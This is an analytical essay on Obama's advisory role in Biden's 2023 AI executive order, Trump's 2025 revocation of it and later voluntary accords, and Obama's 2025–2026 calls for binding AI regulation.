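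Both offices stood to gain from the story of Obama's involvement. Obama would get credit for a major policy, and Biden would get a popular predecessor's name attached to it. But a White House that wanted Biden to look in charge had little reason to invent a role for his old boss, since opponents could easily use it against him. So it seems safe to believe that the conversations took place, though there is more reason to doubt how much they mattered.

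Obama's own words support this. In his interview, four days before the reports came out, he said he had "certainly emphasized in conversations with" the administration that the order was only a start. That is the only advice to the White House he described in the interview, and it concerns what should follow the order. He did not claim any clause as his. He described the order as the Biden administration's work and said he was "glad to see" its plans for recruiting AI specialists, which would be an odd way to talk about a passage he had written. But he may have been leaving the credit to Biden.

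There is good evidence that Obama advised on the order, but very little that he drafted any of it. Neither ABC nor the Examiner cited any documents, and Levy's account from the following year begins with Prabhakar. Drafts of the order, notes of the meetings or a detailed memoir by Zients, Reed or Sullivan could settle the question.

### The claim that Obama was running the White House

Some conservative commentators took the news as proof that Obama still had wider influence over the White House. On Fox News that day, Laura Ingraham said, "We always assumed that Obama was still pulling some of the White House levers". She told viewers that this assumption was right and that he had been "secretly crafting" AI policy, according to a transcript published by Media Matters (2023), a group that monitors conservative media. She also asked what Obama stood to gain, and suggested that AI might be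 his best way to "transform America".

Ingraham based her conclusion on NBC's report, which does not support it. She read out its statement that Obama had held the meetings "at President Biden's request", but a president who asks for advice on one subject has not handed over control. Aides also told NBC that this was the first time Biden had asked Obama to help shape a major policy. The aides were the source of the story, so anyone who distrusts them enough to reject that claim has little reason to trust what they said about AI.

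A White House official told ABC that Biden had been involved "at every turn" in the drafting, but the White House would have said that whether or not it was true. Boak and O'Brien (2023) give better evidence in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, because they wrote on the morning of the signing, before there was any accusation to answer. They described months of meetings and a 70-minute Oval Office session in which Biden reviewed the order.

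Townhall, a conservative website, made the more careful objection that Obama was dealing with companies and guiding policy "without the accountability of being an elected official". It also asked what other policies he might have worked on, but gave no examples. The point about accountability is weaker than it sounds, because Biden signed the order and answered for it, and presidents regularly take advice from unelected people, such as the experts Biden met in San Francisco.

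The press knew about the San Francisco meeting beforehand, but the White House disclosed Obama's role only after Biden had signed the order. Voters and rival companies might reasonably have wanted to know that a former president was talking to AI executives while the government was seeking promises from them. The White House could have mentioned it on 27 June, when reporters asked what the lunch was about.

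## What did the 2025 revocation undo, and what has Obama argued since?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then agencies had done most of the work that had a deadline, so the revocation mattered most for the ongoing duties, especially the one on AI developers. Obama has talked about AI many times since, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the revocation.

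### Trump's two orders

Trump cancelled the AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The U.S. Code lists the AI order 59th, at section 2(ggg). Trump gave one set of reasons for the whole list, accusing the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He complained about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but not about AI.

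Trump gave his reasons for changing AI policy three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Trump did not say which of Biden's provisions had led to bias, but the ones on civil rights are the most likely target.

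Trump needed a second order because revoking Biden's did not undo what agencies had already done to carry it out. Guidance usually stands until the agency withdraws it. Officials therefore had to review everything that stemmed from Biden's order and suspend or revise it where necessary, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

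By the end of the year Trump was describing the revocation in much stronger terms. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said he had ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He credited this to the order of 23 January, though the revocation was in the earlier one. "Paralyze" is hard to defend, because Biden's main demand on developers was for information, and companies kept releasing more capable models while his order was in force. Trump would have had a better case if he had argued that reporting duties tend to grow into heavier requirements, as some free-market critics had feared in 2023.

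### What ended and what survived

The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the government, the provision Obama had described most carefully in his October 2023 statement. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Trump took office. Epoch estimates that the first publicly known model above the 10²⁶ threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the revocation. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could try to restore the duty, and the next one could cancel it again.

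The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST days after Biden signed the order, survived the revocation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test new models before and after release. These agreements were probably the closest the government came to the "independent verification" Obama had asked for, although they were voluntary. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and on working with industry.

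The rules for agencies' own use of AI also survived in altered form. Biden's budget office had issued them in March 2024, and Trump's replaced them in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies still have to test "high-impact" systems before using them, keep people overseeing them and offer a way to appeal. The new memorandum dropped the separate requirement to look for and reduce discrimination.

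The civil rights work fared worst. In 2024 the Labor Department published guidance on federal contractors that use AI in hiring. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that let the department police race and sex discrimination by contractors, so the guidance lost most of its legal basis. That April he told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Much of the discrimination people worry about in AI is of this kind, such as software that wrongly flags people with unusual names. People can still sue under the main civil rights statutes, but they can expect less help from the government.

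Obama had been glad that Biden was considering harms such as bias as well as extreme risks. Trump kept more of the security work than of the work on those other harms. In May 2025, for example, he ordered a revision of Biden's framework for screening purchases of made-to-order DNA, and in its later action plan his administration still wanted federally funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen. That provision is directly relevant to Obama's fear of a new smallpox.

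Trump also set back the government hiring Obama had hoped for. Obama had praised Biden's plan to strengthen the US Digital Service, which Obama had created as president. On the day of the revocation, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting project.

Trump could not undo work that agencies had finished. On the order's first anniversary, Biden's White House announced that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks on schedule. NIST had published its guidance on generative AI in July 2024, and companies could keep using it because it had always been voluntary.

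### From deregulation to a voluntary accord

Trump's advisers published their AI action plan on 23 July 2025, one day after their 180-day deadline. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's main tools as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. Skadden describes federal agencies as driving AI's development and expansion, so the government was not retreating. State AI laws were the obvious alternative for anyone who had lost hope of federal rules, but Trump's December 2025 order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

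In June 2026 Trump moved some way back towards oversight by signing an order on government review of AI models before release. The Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation* describes an optional system in which developers can give the government access to advanced models for security assessments. This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to under Biden.

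By September, leading developers were asking for more than this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

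Musk's agreement is the most surprising, because he had spent more than $250 million helping to elect the president who revoked Biden's order, but he had been calling for AI regulation for years. Altman had favoured licensing in 2023. Their statements are therefore stronger evidence of growing worry among developers than of a change of mind among opponents of Biden's approach.

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal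 controls are due a month later.

This voluntary accord goes further on outside checks than Biden's binding order, which required none. How much further depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

### Obama's talks in 2025

Obama spoke at Hamilton College in New York State on 3 April 2025, ten weeks after the revocation, and said it was the first time he had spoken publicly for a while. According to Rev's transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*, he criticised Trump at length for threatening universities and law firms and for his treatment of the press. He also said the government had spent two months trying to "destroy that order", meaning the international order that the United States and its allies built after the Second World War, not Biden's order on AI.

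The college's president, Steven Tepper, mentioned Obama's past support for guardrails and asked how students should approach AI. Obama talked mainly about work. He said the advanced models available to companies could already code better than 60 or 70 percent of coders, and that anyone outside the top 1 percent would be better off with a liberal arts education. He also asked how we should distribute what we need if machines produce much of it, and where people will find purpose. He put the burden of dealing with deepfakes on citizens, parents and schools, and did not ask for any AI regulation.

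At the Connecticut Forum in Hartford on 17 June, Obama called for regulation of social media. According to a transcript by The Singju Post, he wanted "some government regulatory constraints", within the limits of the First Amendment, on business models that promote the most hateful or polarising voices. On AI, he said only that the revolution was "not overhyped" and that white-collar work would soon change.

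Obama spoke about AI at greatest length in Erie, Pennsylvania, on 16 September. He repeated much of what he had said in 2023, including the smallpox scenario and an executive's comparison of AI to electricity. He added that electricity had arrived over several generations, while AI was coming within a few years. He thought it unlikely but possible that people would end up "bowing to our robot masters", and wanted to be sure that developers knew how to switch their systems off. He considered it more likely that terrorists or a rogue state would use AI as a weapon, and regarded economic disruption as certain.

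He then complained that "essentially five companies", plus a handful in China, were going to determine everyone's fate, according to The Singju Post. "We're not having a public conversation at all" about whether there should be guardrails, he said. Two years earlier he had credited Biden's order with beginning a conversation about AI and jobs. In Erie he mentioned neither the order, which had set some guardrails, nor its revocation.

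*President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, an undated article on the Obama Foundation's website, reports two further conversations, one with a member of the foundation's 2025–26 European programme. Obama argued that governments had helped pay for earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, whereas private companies control AI. He therefore wanted "some public regulatory structure" that would prevent harm and steer AI towards things people need. He suggested that people working on AI should rally around a short list of issues: job losses, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarking.

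He also said he had "not yet seen the kind of effective regulatory framework that we need". Taken literally, this means Biden's order was not such a framework either. But he had called the order only a beginning when it was new, so the remark is not a sign of disappointment with it.

### September 2026

Obama became more direct and more partisan before the 2026 midterm elections. At an event in early September with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, he said his party should campaign on AI. According to a transcript released by his office and quoted by Fortune, he imagined a candidate saying "Here's our plan for safety" and presenting another plan for protecting children. He also wanted candidates to work out where jobs would be lost and how to respond.

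The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes a private fundraiser that appears to be the same event. Obama told donors that the rapid development of AI by corporations "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight.

On 14 September he made the argument to the general public in a post on X. He welcomed the AI companies' agreement on slowing down, but said that "voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough" and warned of a "potential catastrophe", according to the Free Press Journal. *Hmmm* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, reproduces the opening of USA Today's report, which quotes Obama's call for Washington to produce "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs and children, and to spread AI's benefits widely. He also wanted the United States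 to lead in setting global safety standards.

In these passages Obama set out aims but did not say whether he wanted licences, compulsory tests or a new regulator to achieve them. OpenAI had asked for mandatory safety requirements five days earlier, so he was not ahead of the industry in wanting binding rules.

### The case against binding rules

Trump had rejected tighter rules the day before Obama's post. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he thought winning would help with the risks. The argument is serious if China would not slow down too, because American restraint might then give the lead to a government less interested in safety. Obama answered in Erie that the United States could win the competition and still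 respect "public input and public values". He did not explain how, or say what he would give up if the two conflicted.

Trump was less convincing when he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before, and he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. Welborn commented on Obama's post that AI is just what Democrats would want to control. That is a claim about their motives and doesn't show whether the rules would work.

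A more practical objection is that Congress might write a bad law and then be unable to fix it. The Commerce Department could update the computing threshold in Biden's order, but a threshold written into a statute might take years to change. OpenAI's proposal avoids this by tying the rules to what a model can do. The government would then need tests reliable enough to justify legal penalties, which would be hard to develop because the science of testing models is still young.

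Voluntary agreements can also move faster than legislation. Biden said in July 2023 that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). More than three years later, OpenAI was still describing what it would do in the states "until Congress acts". Trump's accord, by contrast, gave the companies about three months to hire auditors.

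Companies can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and those that never signed have made no commitment. The revocation shows that an executive order is not much more durable. Only Congress can make safety duties outlast the president who introduces them. This seems to me the best argument for Obama's position, and he has not made it publicly.

### Did Obama change his mind?

One could read this as a reversal. In 2023 Obama's aides wanted him to get some of the credit for the voluntary commitments, but in 2026 he dismissed voluntary standards as inadequate. In 2023 he also asked Congress only to look for ways to fund the order's work, while Biden was already asking for new laws.

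This reading is doubtful because hardly anyone in 2023 presented the commitments as sufficient. Biden called them "a promising step", and the companies expected regulation to replace them. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that the order Obama endorsed "codified these previously voluntary transparency requirements". In his interview with The Verge, Obama asked for disclosure of safety tests and for independent checks, and said the order was just the start. "Won't be enough" does not contradict any of this, since a person can help secure a promise and still want a law to back it.

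The second reading, that Obama always saw the order as a first step, is closer to the truth, though it can make him sound more consistent than he was. Asking for independent verification in an interview is a milder step than demanding federal laws during an election campaign, and in 2025 he said little about AI regulation even when an interviewer gave him the chance. His general position stayed the same, but by September 2026 he was asking for more, and more urgently.

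Several things could explain the change, and Obama has not said which of them mattered to him. The revocation had shown how easily an executive order can be revoked, AI had become far more capable, its developers were calling for a slowdown, and his party needed a position before the midterms.
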